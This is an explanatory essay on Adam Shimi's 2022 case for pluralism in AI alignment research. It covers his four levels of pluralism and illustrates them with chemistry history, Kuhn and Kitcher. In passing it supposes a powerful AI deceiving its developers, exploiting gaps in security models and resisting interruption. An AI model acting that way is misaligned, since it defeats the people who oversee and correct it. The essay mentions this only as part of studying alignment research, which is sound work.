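# Adam Shimi's "Levels of Pluralism" and his case for many approaches to AI alignment research

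## Adam Shimi, alignment research in 2022, and the question of one approach or many

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend and value. The researchers discussed here worried mostly about a hard version of this problem, aligning systems that would be far more capable than any in 2022, that could change the world on a large scale, and that nobody could be sure of stopping. Adam Shimi compared the task to finding a cure for a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine and no way to test a drug.

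Shimi studied how such a field can learn anything at all. In 2022 he led the epistemology team (epistemology is the study of how people come to know things) at Conjecture, an AI company in London. Between April and November he published a series of posts, mostly on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers share and discuss their work. In many of them he asked whether the field should converge on a single approach or pursue many. He used "pluralism" to mean pursuing several lines of research in parallel. He treated the idea most systematically in "Levels of Pluralism" (27 July 2022), which distinguishes four levels at which research can vary. Some copies of the post are titled with its opening question, "When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?"

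"Pluralism" has another meaning in AI that is easily confused with Shimi's. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ask how a language model can serve people whose values differ, which they call pluralistic alignment. Such a model might lay out every reasonable answer to a question, let its users steer it toward a chosen perspective, or give answers in the same proportions as some population would. Shimi's pluralism concerns how researchers divide their efforts rather than what an AI system does. Either can exist without the other; for example, a hundred rival research programmes could all aim at a machine that obeys one person.

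### The epistemology team at Conjecture

Conjecture announced itself on 8 April 2022 as a for-profit start-up led by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour (Conjecture, 2022). Shimi, until then an independent researcher, was among its early staff. One of the company's initial research directions was the "history and philosophy of alignment". It planned to map existing approaches, translate between them, return to ideas that researchers had dropped too soon, and propose new ones. It also promised a sequence of posts on pluralism.

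By September the team had three members: Shimi, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. In *Methodological Therapy*, Shimi (2022) admitted that the team had so far failed to explain, even to themselves, how better theories of knowledge would speed up alignment research in the short time they thought was left. So they interviewed a handful of researchers about where their time went. The researchers most often named four activities as time-consuming: running experiments, formalizing intuitions, unifying scattered insights, and proving theorems, in that order.

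Shimi responded that people have produced knowledge without each of these activities. Einstein reached relativity without new experiments, by working from known physical laws. Faraday found the principles of electromagnetism through careful experiments and geometric pictures, with no formal theory. Shimi proposed that the team look for "cached methodologies", habitual ideas about how research should go that a researcher no longer notices, and help people change them where they fit badly. The historical cases show that some research can succeed without each activity, but they don't show that alignment research can. Shimi seems to have recognized this problem, since he included a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about all the times armchair reasoning failed.

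Outsiders had mixed views of Conjecture's epistemological work. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an August 2022 survey of the field, Thomas doubted that researchers should study method when they could attack the problem directly, but said he consistently learned a lot from Shimi's posts. Eli was a little more positive and attributed this to expecting more time before advanced AI arrived. Thomas also thought the work fit poorly with Conjecture's timeline, since the theory of knowledge would seem to pay off over the long run, while the company acted as if it had five to ten years. Conjecture (2022) was harsher in its retrospective of 23 November, writing that its epistemological work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it".

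### A few agendas, each with a name attached

Shimi was mainly concerned with conceptual alignment research. When a reader of Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* asked what the phrase covered, he replied that it meant formulating solutions or clarifying the field's main concepts. He added that most people then entering alignment instead ran experiments, often relevant ones, on related questions. Conceptual research, in this sense, is not limited to one kind of AI. Shimi counted Paul Christiano's work as mostly conceptual, for example, even though Christiano coined the term "prosaic alignment" for the study of AI built with roughly the machine-learning methods already in use.

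In 2022 this research amounted to a few agendas, sustained programmes that each belonged to one person or a very small group. The best known were these:

- Paul Christiano, at the Alignment Research Center, worked on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means training one model to report what another model believes about the world, even where human judges would believe something else.
- John Wentworth studied "natural abstractions", the hypothesis that very different minds settle on the same high-level concepts, in the hope of pointing an AI reliably at things in the world.
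- Vanessa Kosoy was developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of imprecise probability for agents that cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains them.
- Evan Hubinger looked for a property that would rule out deception in a model and that developers could check at every point in training.
- Steve Byrnes asked how to align an AI whose learning algorithms resemble those of the human brain.

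The groups were tiny. Thomas and Eli counted three researchers at Christiano's centre, about two on Wentworth's agenda and about four on brain-like AI, compared with about thirty alignment researchers at OpenAI. Their methods also had little in common. Kosoy's programme relies on mathematical proofs and Byrnes's on neuroscience, and Byrnes and Christiano started from different guesses about what kind of AI would be dangerous. A scientist from an established field could easily conclude that alignment research was still immature.

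### Kuhn's single paradigm

That conclusion has a respectable source in Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a mature science works within one paradigm at a time, a shared framework from which its members learn which problems matter and what a solution looks like. Kuhn called the work inside a paradigm normal science. Most of it is puzzle-solving, and it moves quickly because researchers don't have to argue about the foundations again. When too many puzzles remain unsolved, a crisis follows, and sometimes a revolution that replaces the old paradigm with a new one.

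In "Levels of Pluralism", Shimi calls this position extreme, but he thinks a milder version is everywhere, which holds that fewer approaches are better and one would be ideal, since there is only one correct answer. Reading the history of science had convinced him instead that parallel lines of research are common and part of how science works, especially outside physics, which he calls "quite an unrepresentative science".

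Kuhn's account allows for more variety than Shimi's summary suggests. Kuhn held that before a science acquires its first paradigm, it consists of competing schools, as the study of light did before Newton. Alignment in 2022 surely fit that description, so a follower of Kuhn should have expected many approaches too. Their disagreement is that Kuhn sees competing schools as a stage that a field leaves behind when it succeeds, whereas Shimi thinks variety can be worth keeping and organizing for as long as the problem requires it.

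### Why physics is a bad model

Shimi explained the complaint about physics in Conjecture's *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy*, a short post of 20 August 2022. His example is the "dull function hypothesis", his name for a rule of thumb in the physicist A. Zee's book *Fly by Night Physics* (2020). The rule is that a physicist guessing the function behind some data should choose a boring one, such as a constant or an exponential, with no wild behaviour anywhere. This usually works in physics. Shimi sees no reason to expect the same of the functions behind advanced machine-learning tasks or social processes, which he thinks are far more complex. Physicists would then owe part of their success to working on problems that happened to be easy to learn about, and a field that copies their methods may be copying habits that work only on such problems.

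One rule of thumb is weak evidence about a whole science, and Shimi gives no worked case from machine learning to compare with Zee's. One result from the field even seems to count against him, since the error of large language models falls along smooth power laws as developers add computing power and data, and a power law is a very simple function. But those laws describe how training goes, and Shimi presumably had in mind the functions that the models learn. Zee's example does support a narrower point, which is all Shimi needs, that a method's record in one field is weak evidence about another until somebody has compared the circumstances of both.

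In the same post, Shimi criticizes three philosophers for missing the possibility that a strategy that works in one field might fail in another. Karl Popper held that a theory must be discarded once observation falsifies it or it contradicts itself. Shimi replies that discarding the theory was sometimes a mistake, and cites Copernicus and Galileo on the moving Earth and Kekulé on the structure of benzene. He says Kuhn tied maturity to a single paradigm and so overlooked advances that depended on several approaches at once, including the nineteenth-century work on chemical formulas. In Shimi's view, Paul Feyerabend made good criticisms of Popper but concluded that science has no rules and "anything goes", and so refused to see the regularities in the history of science. Shimi adds that his own position is not relativism about truth, since only the methods vary.

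The charge fits Popper better than it fits Feyerabend, who denied holding "anything goes" as a principle and said he wanted to persuade readers that every methodology has its limits. Shimi's own view is close to this, but he went further by wanting to build a toolbox of epistemic strategies, or ways of producing knowledge, that describes the circumstances in which each one works. He described this as his job at Conjecture. "Levels of Pluralism" is an early piece of that toolbox and covers the strategy of pluralism.

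### Epistemological vigilance

Choosing a strategy for alignment requires knowing alignment's circumstances, which Shimi (2022) had tried to describe in June in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*. Epistemological vigilance is the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's concepts, models and experiments. Shimi found the term in *Le métier de sociologue*, by the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, who had borrowed it from Gaston Bachelard, an early twentieth-century French philosopher of science. Sociologists badly need the habit because they belong to the world they study and already have opinions about it. For example, if a researcher asks children to sort their games into three ready-made categories and then concludes that play comes in three kinds, the researcher's own categories produced that result.

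Bachelard believed that science advances when people expose a hidden assumption and reshape it, which he called an epistemological rupture. Shimi notes that this closely resembles Kuhn's revolutions, and says that French students had been learning it for over fifty years when Kuhn's book appeared. Bachelard did precede Kuhn, but by less than fifty years, since his main books on the subject date from the 1930s.

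In discussing alignment, Shimi lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing. The first is boundedness. Bridge designers can estimate the load a bridge has to carry, and most cryptography is secure only against attackers with limited computing time, but nobody in 2022 had a useful limit on what a future AI might be able to do. Another assumption is direct access. Chemists can examine their substances directly, but alignment researchers did not yet have the systems they were worried about, much as geologists and archaeologists study things that lie in the past. Shimi also lists iteration. The Apollo engineers got people to the Moon by testing parts until they stopped breaking, but a powerful enough AI that goes wrong may not leave anyone a second try.

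The remaining assumptions concern prediction. Physicists can often predict a gas's behaviour by averaging over the ways it might behave now. Shimi calls a loose version of this "relaxed ergodicity" and expects it to break down, because a system that pushes the world hard toward some outcome makes improbable states probable. "Closedness" means that one can study a thing apart from its surroundings. It fails in computer security, where attackers exploit details the formal model left out, such as a processor's power consumption, and Shimi expects a strong AI to exploit such gaps too. Finally, a "Newtonian" system moves the way one pushes it. Cancers often violate this assumption, because a tumour may adapt to a drug that blocks one signalling pathway by relying on another.

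Shimi says that other fields have faced each of these difficulties, but he considers alignment unique because all six assumptions are in doubt at once and the difficulties make each other worse. For example, waiting for powerful systems to arrive would restore direct access, but waiting is sensible only if people can survive a failed first attempt, and nobody can promise that without a limit on what the system can do. He asks readers to debate the assumptions and does not insist that they reject them, although an appendix states Conjecture's position that all six fail by default. If Conjecture is right, alignment researchers cannot simply adopt the method of a successful science and expect it to work.

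### The order of the posts

The series began on 9 April, the day after Conjecture's launch, with *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, in which Shimi (2022) wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but thought the field was making progress. A week later he invited applications to Refine, a three-month incubator for people with new agendas. The post on vigilance followed on 6 June. He published three more posts in July: *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* on the 20th, "Levels of Pluralism" on the 27th, and one on "unbounded atomic optimization" on the 29th. He used that term to state the alignment problem abstractly, as impact on the world that has no known limit and that nobody can in practice interrupt. "Shapes of Mind and Pluralism in Alignment" and the post on physics followed in August, and *Methodological Therapy* on 22 September. The series ended on 24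 November with Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, which announced that the company planned no further cohorts.

In "Levels of Pluralism", Shimi separates the levels, illustrates them mostly from the history of chemistry and other sciences, and proposes conditions under which variety is useful at each. He says the point is "not (yet) to argue for pluralism", and he leaves applying those conditions to alignment as a "massive" next step. In the companion posts, chiefly *Productive Mistakes* and *How to Diversify*, he argues that alignment itself needs more approaches than it had.

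## The four levels of pluralism and when each one pays

### Evidence as objects in a space

Shimi connects his four levels by picturing a research problem as a space with very many dimensions, containing "bits of evidence", the pieces of information that would help solve the problem. Some of these bits cluster in what he calls veins, which can be rich or poor, and a researcher with the right method can keep mining a vein. Since people are bad at thinking in many dimensions, they look at the space through simplified views that keep some aspects and flatten the others. These views are operationalizations, the sets of choices that make a general problem concrete enough to work on.

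One operationalization may reveal many bits of evidence, while another lets some obscure others. The difference is roughly like that between views of a tin can, which looks like a disc from above and a rectangle from the side. Someone who has seen only one outline will probably guess the shape wrong.

Shimi's picture is an aid to intuition, not a mathematical model, because he doesn't define a distance in this space or explain how to count the bits. He uses it to find a separate condition for each of four ways research can vary. Researchers can vary their own methods, their approaches to an agreed version of the problem, the version they work on, or the problem itself.

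### Individual pluralism

A single researcher or research tradition practises individual pluralism by mixing methods, ideas and analogies. Shimi's model is the historical scientist. In *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, Currie (2018) argues that geologists, palaeontologists and archaeologists have learned so much about the deep past from mere traces because they are "methodological omnivores", who adapt whatever technique might help with the case in front of them.

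One of his examples is a burial at Tikal, a Maya city in the lowlands of Guatemala. Sometime in the fifth century AD, people there dug a pit, filled it with fuel and threw in two males, who were dead, dying or about to burn to death. Chinchilla Mazariegos, Tiesler and colleagues (2015), in *Myth, Ritual and Human Sacrifice in Early Classic Mesoamerica*, tried to work out what had happened and why. Currie counts six kinds of evidence in their reconstruction:

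- the condition of the remains, which revealed details of the deaths and the burning
- isotopes, which hinted at where the two had come from
- texts from the colonial period, such as missionaries' reports
- oral stories that ethnographers had written down
- the architecture of Maya ruins
- surviving images

Chinchilla Mazariegos and colleagues concluded that the killing re-enacted the mythical birth of the sun and the moon. They could not have inferred a motive from the bones alone, and stories from many centuries later would have been poor evidence about a fifth-century pit if nothing in it had matched them.

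Shimi's counterexamples are the physicists Albert Einstein and Ludwig Boltzmann, who succeeded with few methods. Each had strong principles to guide him. Einstein knew what a field theory should look like and refused to accept action at a distance, while Boltzmann had the mathematical building blocks of statistical mechanics. Shimi concludes only that they didn't need a wide range of methods, not that a wider range would have been useless. He notes that Einstein called himself a methodological opportunist, but thinks Einstein's practice was more focused than that.

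Shimi considers individual pluralism worthwhile when the available sources of information are poor and the useful bits are scattered, because collecting them takes many different tricks. A researcher with a rich source can keep working on it.

The philosopher Teru Miyake raised a problem for the optimistic half of this in a review of Currie's book, *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*. Miyake agreed that historical scientists can find extra sources of evidence, but complained that Currie rarely assesses how strong that evidence is. Many weak clues may still make a weak case. Miyake also warned of "garden path" research, in which scientists spend years, possibly decades, building on a working hypothesis that turns out to be false. Currie himself distrusts general theories of scientific method because he thinks that what justifies a conclusion depends on the local details, so he might well resist a general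 criterion built on his own examples.

### Approach pluralism

Most people probably think of approach pluralism when they hear "pluralism." Several groups attack the same problem in different ways, and ideally their failures are independent. Shimi adds that the operationalization stays fixed at this level, meaning that everyone agrees on the concrete question but disagrees about how to answer it.

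Shimi takes his main example from Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge. In 1800, William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle put wires from the newly invented battery into water. Granados Mateo recounts in *Is Water H₂O? (2)* that hydrogen came off at one wire and oxygen at the other, nearly two inches away. Chemists who followed Antoine Lavoisier already believed that water was a compound of these two elements, and splitting it by electricity (electrolysis) seemed to confirm this. But if the current split each particle of water in two, it was unclear why the pieces appeared so far apart, with nothing visible happening in between. Chang (2012) calls this the distance problem in *Water*, a lecture based on his book *Is Water H2O?*.

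Johann Wilhelm Ritter held that water was an element, which combined with negative electricity at one wire to make hydrogen and with positive electricity at the other to make oxygen. This explained why the two gases appeared at separate wires. Those who held that water was a compound had three main replies. Gaspard Monge thought that the current removed one constituent from the water around each wire and left an excess of the other. Some proposed that electricity combined with one constituent, carried it invisibly through the liquid and released it at the far wire. Theodor Grotthuss proposed a chain of water molecules between the wires. When the negative wire took a hydrogen from the nearest molecule, the oxygen left behind took a hydrogen from the next molecule, and so on along the chain, so only the two ends gave off gas.

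None of these convinced everybody. According to *Electrolysis*, a chapter of Chang's book, electrochemistry progressed for nearly a century without agreement on such basic questions. Experimenters standardized their equipment, and each competing theory contributed something. Svante Arrhenius then proposed that some molecules in a solution split into electrically charged particles, or ions, before anyone switches on a current. Chang argues that Arrhenius drew on three rival systems. Jöns Jacob Berzelius contributed the idea of charged particles, Michael Faraday relaxed the assumption that simple electrical attraction explained everything, and Rudolf Clausius contributed the idea that molecules break up spontaneously through their own motion. Chang thinks that if one of the three systems had held a monopoly, Arrhenius could not have made his breakthrough in the same form or by the same route.

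That qualification makes the claim safe but fairly weak. Without Faraday or Clausius, somebody might have reached ions by another route, earlier or later, and we can't tell from the history which. The chemists were also less tolerant than the summary suggests. They pushed Ritter's theory aside without refuting it, and Granados Mateo describes how the idea that water is a compound went from a hypothesis to a condition for further work. So the useful variety existed among chemists who firmly agreed that water is a compound. This fits Shimi's idea of levels fairly well, since a field can converge on one thing and keep its options open on another, but it doesn't show that keeping every option open is best.

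Shimi's summary of the chemistry also needs a correction. He writes that the old question was ill-posed because electrolysis doesn't split water and instead acts on the ions in it. Overall, it does split water. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hydrogen Production* gives these reactions for a common type of electrolyser, in which hydrogen ions pass through a membrane:

- at the positive electrode, 2 H₂O → O₂ + 4 H⁺ + 4 e⁻
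- at the negative electrode, 4 H⁺ + 4 e⁻ → 2 H₂

Adding the two lines cancels the ions and the electrons and leaves 2 H₂O → 2 H₂ + O₂. In an alkaline cell, whole water molecules break up at the negative electrode, while hydroxide ions react at the positive one. London South Bank University's *Water electrolysis* defines the process as the decomposition of water into the two gases, and says it is much harder to understand than teachers usually suggest. The mistake in 1800 was to assume that the hydrogen and the oxygen had to come from the same molecule at the same moment. Different molecules react at the two electrodes, and ions carry charge between them. Shimi's point about rival theories still holds, although this explanation supports the Lavoisierians more than he implies.

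Newtonian mechanics is his example of success with a single approach. Physicists learned a great deal from the principles Newton laid down in the *Principia*, enough to send rockets into space. Shimi concludes that approach pluralism is useful when the evidence lies in more than one place. There might be several rich sources, one rich source plus scattered evidence elsewhere, or only scattered evidence that forms loose groups.

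### Operationalization pluralism

Researchers can also disagree about what the concrete question is. The physicist Percy Bridgman introduced operational definitions to understand how physicists extend a measurement to new domains. Shimi uses "operationalization" more broadly, for all the decisions that make a problem concrete, including how to formalize it. Physicists have three formalizations of classical mechanics, the Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, and each works best in different settings.

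In Shimi's alignment examples, a researcher who moves from prosaic alignment to brain-like AI changes the operationalization, because a different system needs aligning. Christiano's work on eliciting latent knowledge and Hubinger's search for a property that rules out deception both assume existing machine-learning methods, so they share an operationalization and differ only in approach.

Shimi thinks the level of operationalizations is easy to overlook and risky to get wrong. An operationalization brings strong, detailed assumptions, and people absorb them so completely that they stop questioning them. These assumptions may also fill in details that the general problem never specified. Working on several operationalizations at once gives researchers a chance to notice these assumptions, because people with different assumptions will disagree.

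The historical example, again from Chang, is how chemists learned the formula of water. In the early nineteenth century they could measure that 1 gram of hydrogen combines with 8 grams of oxygen, but they could not see atoms. If water is HO, with equal numbers of both atoms, an oxygen atom must weigh 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If water is H₂O, there are half as many oxygen atoms as hydrogen atoms, so each oxygen atom must weigh 16 times as much as a hydrogen atom. In general, with *n* hydrogen atoms for every *m* oxygen atoms, the oxygen atom weighs 8*n*/*m* times as much. A chemist could choose any formula and calculate a matching atomic weight, or choose the weight and calculate the formula. To get started, John Dalton assumed the simplest combination, HO.

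Measuring more compounds didn't help by itself. Chang lists several systems that chemists used during the century, and three of them show why. All three set hydrogen at 1.

| System | Oxygen | Silver | Water | Silver oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmelin | 8 | 108 | HO | AgO |
| Berzelius (1826) | 16 | 216 | H₂O | AgO |
| Gerhardt | 16 | 108 | H₄O₂ | Ag₂O |

In every row, water has 8 grams of oxygen per gram of hydrogen, and silver oxide has 13.5 grams of silver per gram of oxygen (108/8, 216/16, and 2 × 108/16). Weighing these compounds therefore could not have shown which row was correct.

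Amedeo Avogadro tried to resolve this circularity by comparing gas volumes. Two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, which suggests H₂O if equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles. But the reaction produces two volumes of water vapour, and there should be only one volume if each oxygen particle is a single atom that ends up in one water molecule. Avogadro therefore proposed that the particles of both gases are pairs of atoms, H₂ and O₂, so that each oxygen particle supplies two water molecules. He was right, but most chemists found this arbitrary. Many believed that atoms bond because they carry opposite charges, and could see no reason why two identical atoms should stick together. His ideas were not generally accepted for about fifty years.

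Chang finds five systems of atomic chemistry in use at the time. Some chemists worked from combining weights alone. Others started from what electrolysis could separate, and a third group followed Avogadro in using volumes as well as weights. Organic chemists classified compounds by which parts they could replace, and a fifth group tried to determine the geometry of molecules directly. The organic chemists supplied some of the decisive clues. Alexander Williamson treated alcohol as water with one hydrogen replaced by an ethyl group, and ether as water with both replaced. If chemists can replace the hydrogen in water in two separate steps, they can infer that a water molecule contains at least two hydrogen atoms without knowing any atomic weights. Arguments of this kind led to the idea of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form. The formulas matched those from the volume method well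 enough, and by the 1860s chemists had largely agreed on H₂O.

This case supports Shimi better than electrolysis does. The problem really was circular, each system gave access to facts that the others handled badly, and the answer came from fitting them together. The case is also relevant to his disagreement with Kuhn, which he places mainly at this level. Chang says the five systems were more like Kuhn's paradigms than mere theories because they had their own aims and activities, yet they flourished side by side during normal science.

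Shimi's example of success with one operationalization is comparative linguistics, a field he says he was still reading up on. Linguists reconstruct lost parent languages, such as Proto-Indo-European, by attributing similarities between languages to common descent and most differences to changes in sound. This has worked remarkably well. In 1879 Ferdinand de Saussure inferred that the parent language had sounds which no descendant then known preserved, and decades later Jerzy Kuryłowicz found a consonant in Hittite in several of the places where the theory required one. But the example is less pure than Shimi suggests, because although common descent dominated the field, linguists also needed other explanations of similarity. Johannes Schmidt argued as early as 1872 that changes also spread like waves between neighbouring dialects, and linguists have to identify borrowed words before they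 can trust a reconstruction.

By Shimi's criterion, operationalization pluralism is worthwhile when several operationalizations are decently productive, even if one is much better than the rest. A field with few researchers needs a reason not to put them all on the best one. The tin can example suggests that a worse operationalization is worth someone's time because it may reveal something the better one can't show at all. This argument fails if the worse one only shows the same things less clearly, and "decently productive" doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

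### Problem pluralism

At the top level, researchers vary the problem itself, which in the picture means moving to a different space. Shimi expects this to be a distraction unless the bits of evidence in the new space are strongly tied to those in the original. He couldn't find a concrete historical example where it helped, and thinks it is usually a mistake.

Shimi worries that if researchers may choose among many problems, they will drift toward the easier ones. This is tolerable when the goal is knowledge in general, but not when a field has to solve one particular problem. He calls the danger "Avoiding The Hard Bit", a phrase he takes from John Wentworth. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth says that looking for clever ways around the hard things is by far the most common failure among people who consider themselves alignment researchers. Most often, he says, they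 propose leaving the hard parts to some future AI and merely aligning that AI.

The Alignment Forum post *Focus on the hardest part first* distinguishes solving an easier problem because the solution will help with the hard one from working on the easier problem to avoid the hard one because it looks too hard. Shimi's criterion makes nearly the same distinction. In practice the two can look identical for years, and the researcher may not know which one they are doing.

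The history of water's formula arguably contains the example Shimi was missing. The organic chemists who developed the substitution method mainly wanted to classify compounds, and according to Chang many of them denied that their formulas described the real structure of molecules. They were working on a different problem, but their results were decisive in establishing water's formula. Shimi could answer that classification was just another way of making "what are things made of?" concrete, but then the boundary between the top two levels depends on how broadly one describes the original problem. The boundary below it has a similar weakness. Ritter treated water as an element, so he had no need to explain how the fragments of a molecule got so far apart. One could say that he changed the question rather than just offering another answer to it.

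### How far the criteria can guide anyone

Shimi expects pluralism to yield the most at the two middle levels, approaches and operationalizations. Individual researchers can often manage with a few methods because many problems have at least one very productive line of research, and pluralism about problems is too easy to get wrong.

The criteria are hard to apply in advance because they depend on where the evidence lies, and researchers mostly learn that by doing the research. When Arrhenius brought his theory to his professor, Per Cleve, Cleve called it very interesting and said goodbye. Cleve later explained, as Chang quotes Arrhenius, that people form many theories and almost all of them prove wrong, so he had assumed this one would soon disappear too. That was a sensible assumption about a random theory, but it made him miss a good one. A field that doesn't know where its evidence lies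 has a reason to look in several places, but the same reasoning would recommend variety to almost any young science, and Shimi wanted criteria that distinguish between cases.

His examples can't test the criteria either, because he judges the veins after seeing how the research went. He infers that Einstein had a rich vein from the fact that Einstein succeeded with few methods. To test the criteria, someone would have to describe the state of the evidence in a field first, predict which level of variety would help, and then check. The test would also have to include failures, such as fields where parallel lines of work wasted decades, and Shimi gives none. His two main cases come from Chang, a committed advocate of pluralism. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) summarizes Chang's thesis as saying that science progresses better when a discipline maintains several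 incommensurable systems of practice. Chang goes further than Shimi needs to, and would keep such systems going permanently, because he doubts that people will ever find one that meets all their needs. Someone with that goal can count a century of productive disagreement as a success, but someone waiting for a solution might not, and the formula of water took about fifty years to settle.

Shimi also sets aside how hard and confusing it is for researchers to keep several approaches going, whether a field has enough people and money, and how its institutions could organize the variety. He wants to find the ideal strategy first and add these complications afterwards, much as physicists begin with an approximation. This is an odd model, given how often he warns against copying physics. He concedes that the human factors may matter so much that they belong in the ideal answer. They probably did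 matter that much for alignment in 2022, because dividing its tiny groups further could have left nobody with enough help to finish anything. Shimi calls his criteria tentative and says someone would have to make them more concrete before applying them to a case like alignment.

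## The argument that alignment needs many approaches, and the objections

Shimi argued for variety in alignment research over several posts and never laid the argument out step by step. It comes to four claims:

1. No alignment proposal of 2022 was good enough on its own.
2. Solutions to hard problems usually grow out of "productive mistakes", wrong or incomplete ideas that capture part of the answer.
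3. Researchers who all study a problem from the same angle find less and less new evidence.
4. The evidence about alignment is scattered, and different people are good at finding different parts of it.

Shimi concludes that the field should have many kinds of researchers and many agendas, including some he would bet against. He made the first three claims in April 2022, in "Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers", and added the fourth in August, after discussing his incubator with other people.

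### No proposal is good enough

Shimi supports the first claim by saying what he doubts about each of the main agendas. For example, he disagrees with how Christiano's centre states the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, with its constraints, and with every solution proposed so far. He is also unsure whether Wentworth's natural abstractions exist, or whether anyone could extract them from a model if they do. He gives each agenda only a sentence or two, so readers see little of his reasoning.

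People who think alignment is easier than Shimi does can reject this claim. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares (2022), who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines someone who says that a little cleverness during training may be enough to keep an AI's goals on track. Soares disagrees with this view and admits that his version of it is close to a straw man. But Shimi's claim does depend on the assumption that alignment is as hard as he thinks.

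Even if Shimi is right, it doesn't yet follow that the field should pursue many approaches. A proposal that isn't good enough today might become good enough if more people worked on it, so the field could instead put everyone on the best one.

### Productive mistakes

Shimi took the term from the mathematician Goro Shimura. In a 1989 memoir of his friend Yutaka Taniyama, Shimura wrote that Taniyama was by no means sloppy but made "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimura envied him for this and tried to imitate him, but found good mistakes quite difficult to make. A conjecture named after the two men connects two kinds of mathematical object that had seemed unrelated. Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's last theorem by proving a large part of it.

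Shimi thinks most big discoveries begin with mistakes of this kind. Copernicus's model of the heavens did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. Einstein built on many failed attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism. Shimi also borrows a habit from the investor Paul Graham, who says nearly all successful start-ups looked lame at first. When Graham hears a lame idea, he asks "What Microsoft is this the Altair Basic of?" Altair Basic was the modest piece of software Microsoft started with.

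Shimi reads alignment agendas the same way. He wants people to continue the work on eliciting latent knowledge because it pushes others to solve the problem or explain why it is impossible or misses something important. He values Wentworth's work for changing how people think about the "fragility of value", the worry that an AI with a slightly wrong picture of human values could destroy most of what people care about. Either agenda could be useful in these ways even if it fails.

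A commenter on Shimi's post agreed that many great ideas had looked like garbage, but would bet that many other ideas that looked like garbage were garbage. The commenter asked whether the good ideas had any recognizable qualities at the time, or came from recognizable environments. Shimi had conceded that most weird analogies would be garbage, but his examples are all successes, so they don't show how often an unpromising idea turns out well. Shimura's remark also poses a problem for Shimi, because if even a first-rate mathematician could not learn to make good mistakes, a field may not get more of them by encouraging people to make more mistakes.

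Alignment researchers also have to solve one particular problem. As a commenter pointed out, it isn't enough to show that unpromising ideas often led to important discoveries, because the discoveries may have been about something else. In one of Shimi's own examples, computer science emerged from the arid debate over the foundations of mathematics. But David Hilbert and his followers had wanted to prove that mathematics was complete and consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that they couldn't. The computer was a valuable by-product, but alignment researchers can't count on a by-product to solve their problem. The chemists in Shimi's other cases did answer the questions they had started with, eventually explaining electrolysis and finding the formula of water.

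They also took decades, while Shimi was working with a deadline of 5 to 15 years. He concedes that science has historically been far too slow for this, and says people should find ways to speed it up, for example by studying what held it back. That was the purpose of his team at Conjecture, so in 2022 faster progress was still only hoped for.

### Ten copies of the best researcher

Alignment researchers sometimes asked each other which colleague they would most like to have ten copies of. Shimi thinks the question overlooks the value of variety, because nobody is good at finding every relevant kind of evidence. He contrasts Einstein with Henri Poincaré, whom he considers clearly the greater mathematician. Shimi thinks Einstein succeeded because he was good at noticing what the known laws of physics already implied, which ten copies of Poincaré might have missed. Stronger mathematicians then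 developed the theory further.

An example with invented numbers, not Shimi's, helps to show when this reasoning works. It follows the philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) treats the chance that a line of research succeeds as depending on how many people pursue it. Suppose that *n* researchers on approach A succeed with probability 0.5(1 − 0.7ⁿ), and *n* researchers on approach B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7ⁿ). A is more likely to succeed than B with the same number of researchers, but the returns diminish quickly. The first researcher on A adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success, while the tenth adds only 0.6.

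If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), where *a* and *b* are their separate chances. With ten researchers, the results are:

| On A | On B | Chance of success if A and B are independent | Chance of success if B works only where A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
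| 5 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the best split is six people on A and four on B, even though B is the worse approach. Starting with everyone on A, moving even one person to B helps. But if B can succeed only in cases where A also succeeds, each person who moves to B makes the field slightly worse off. So Shimi's conclusion requires the approaches to fail for different reasons, in addition to having diminishing returns.

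The size of the field matters too. With the same formulas and only two or three researchers, it is better to put everybody on A, even if the approaches are independent. B becomes worth starting with a fourth researcher. The exact threshold is arbitrary because the numbers are made up, but a similar threshold could have mattered to alignment researchers in 2022, when some agendas had about two people each. Shimi could answer that the field was growing, so newcomers should start something new.

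Kitcher was particularly interested in the gap between what is good for a community and what each scientist would choose. If all ten researchers pick the more promising approach, they all pick A. A commenter on Shimi's August post noticed a related problem in alignment. People who hope for surprises in the field have an incentive not to discourage even its less promising researchers, much as investors back many start-up founders without believing that founding a company is the best choice for each of them. The commenter didn't think this was necessarily bad, but someone deciding whether to spend several years on an agenda that is unlikely to succeed would probably want to know about this incentive.

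### Shapes of mind

In August, Shimi tried to explain why different people find different evidence. He suggested that each person has a "shape of mind", the family of operationalizations that comes most naturally to them.

Shimi gives three sources for a person's shape of mind. The most obvious is education. Wentworth approaches alignment like a statistical physicist, while Christiano approaches it like a theoretical computer scientist, proposing a method and then looking for a case that breaks it. The second is deep knowledge of other subjects, which lets people notice more connections. The third is a person's past life, including the parts unrelated to research. People from a background where some common assumption about the world makes no sense can spot that assumption more easily.

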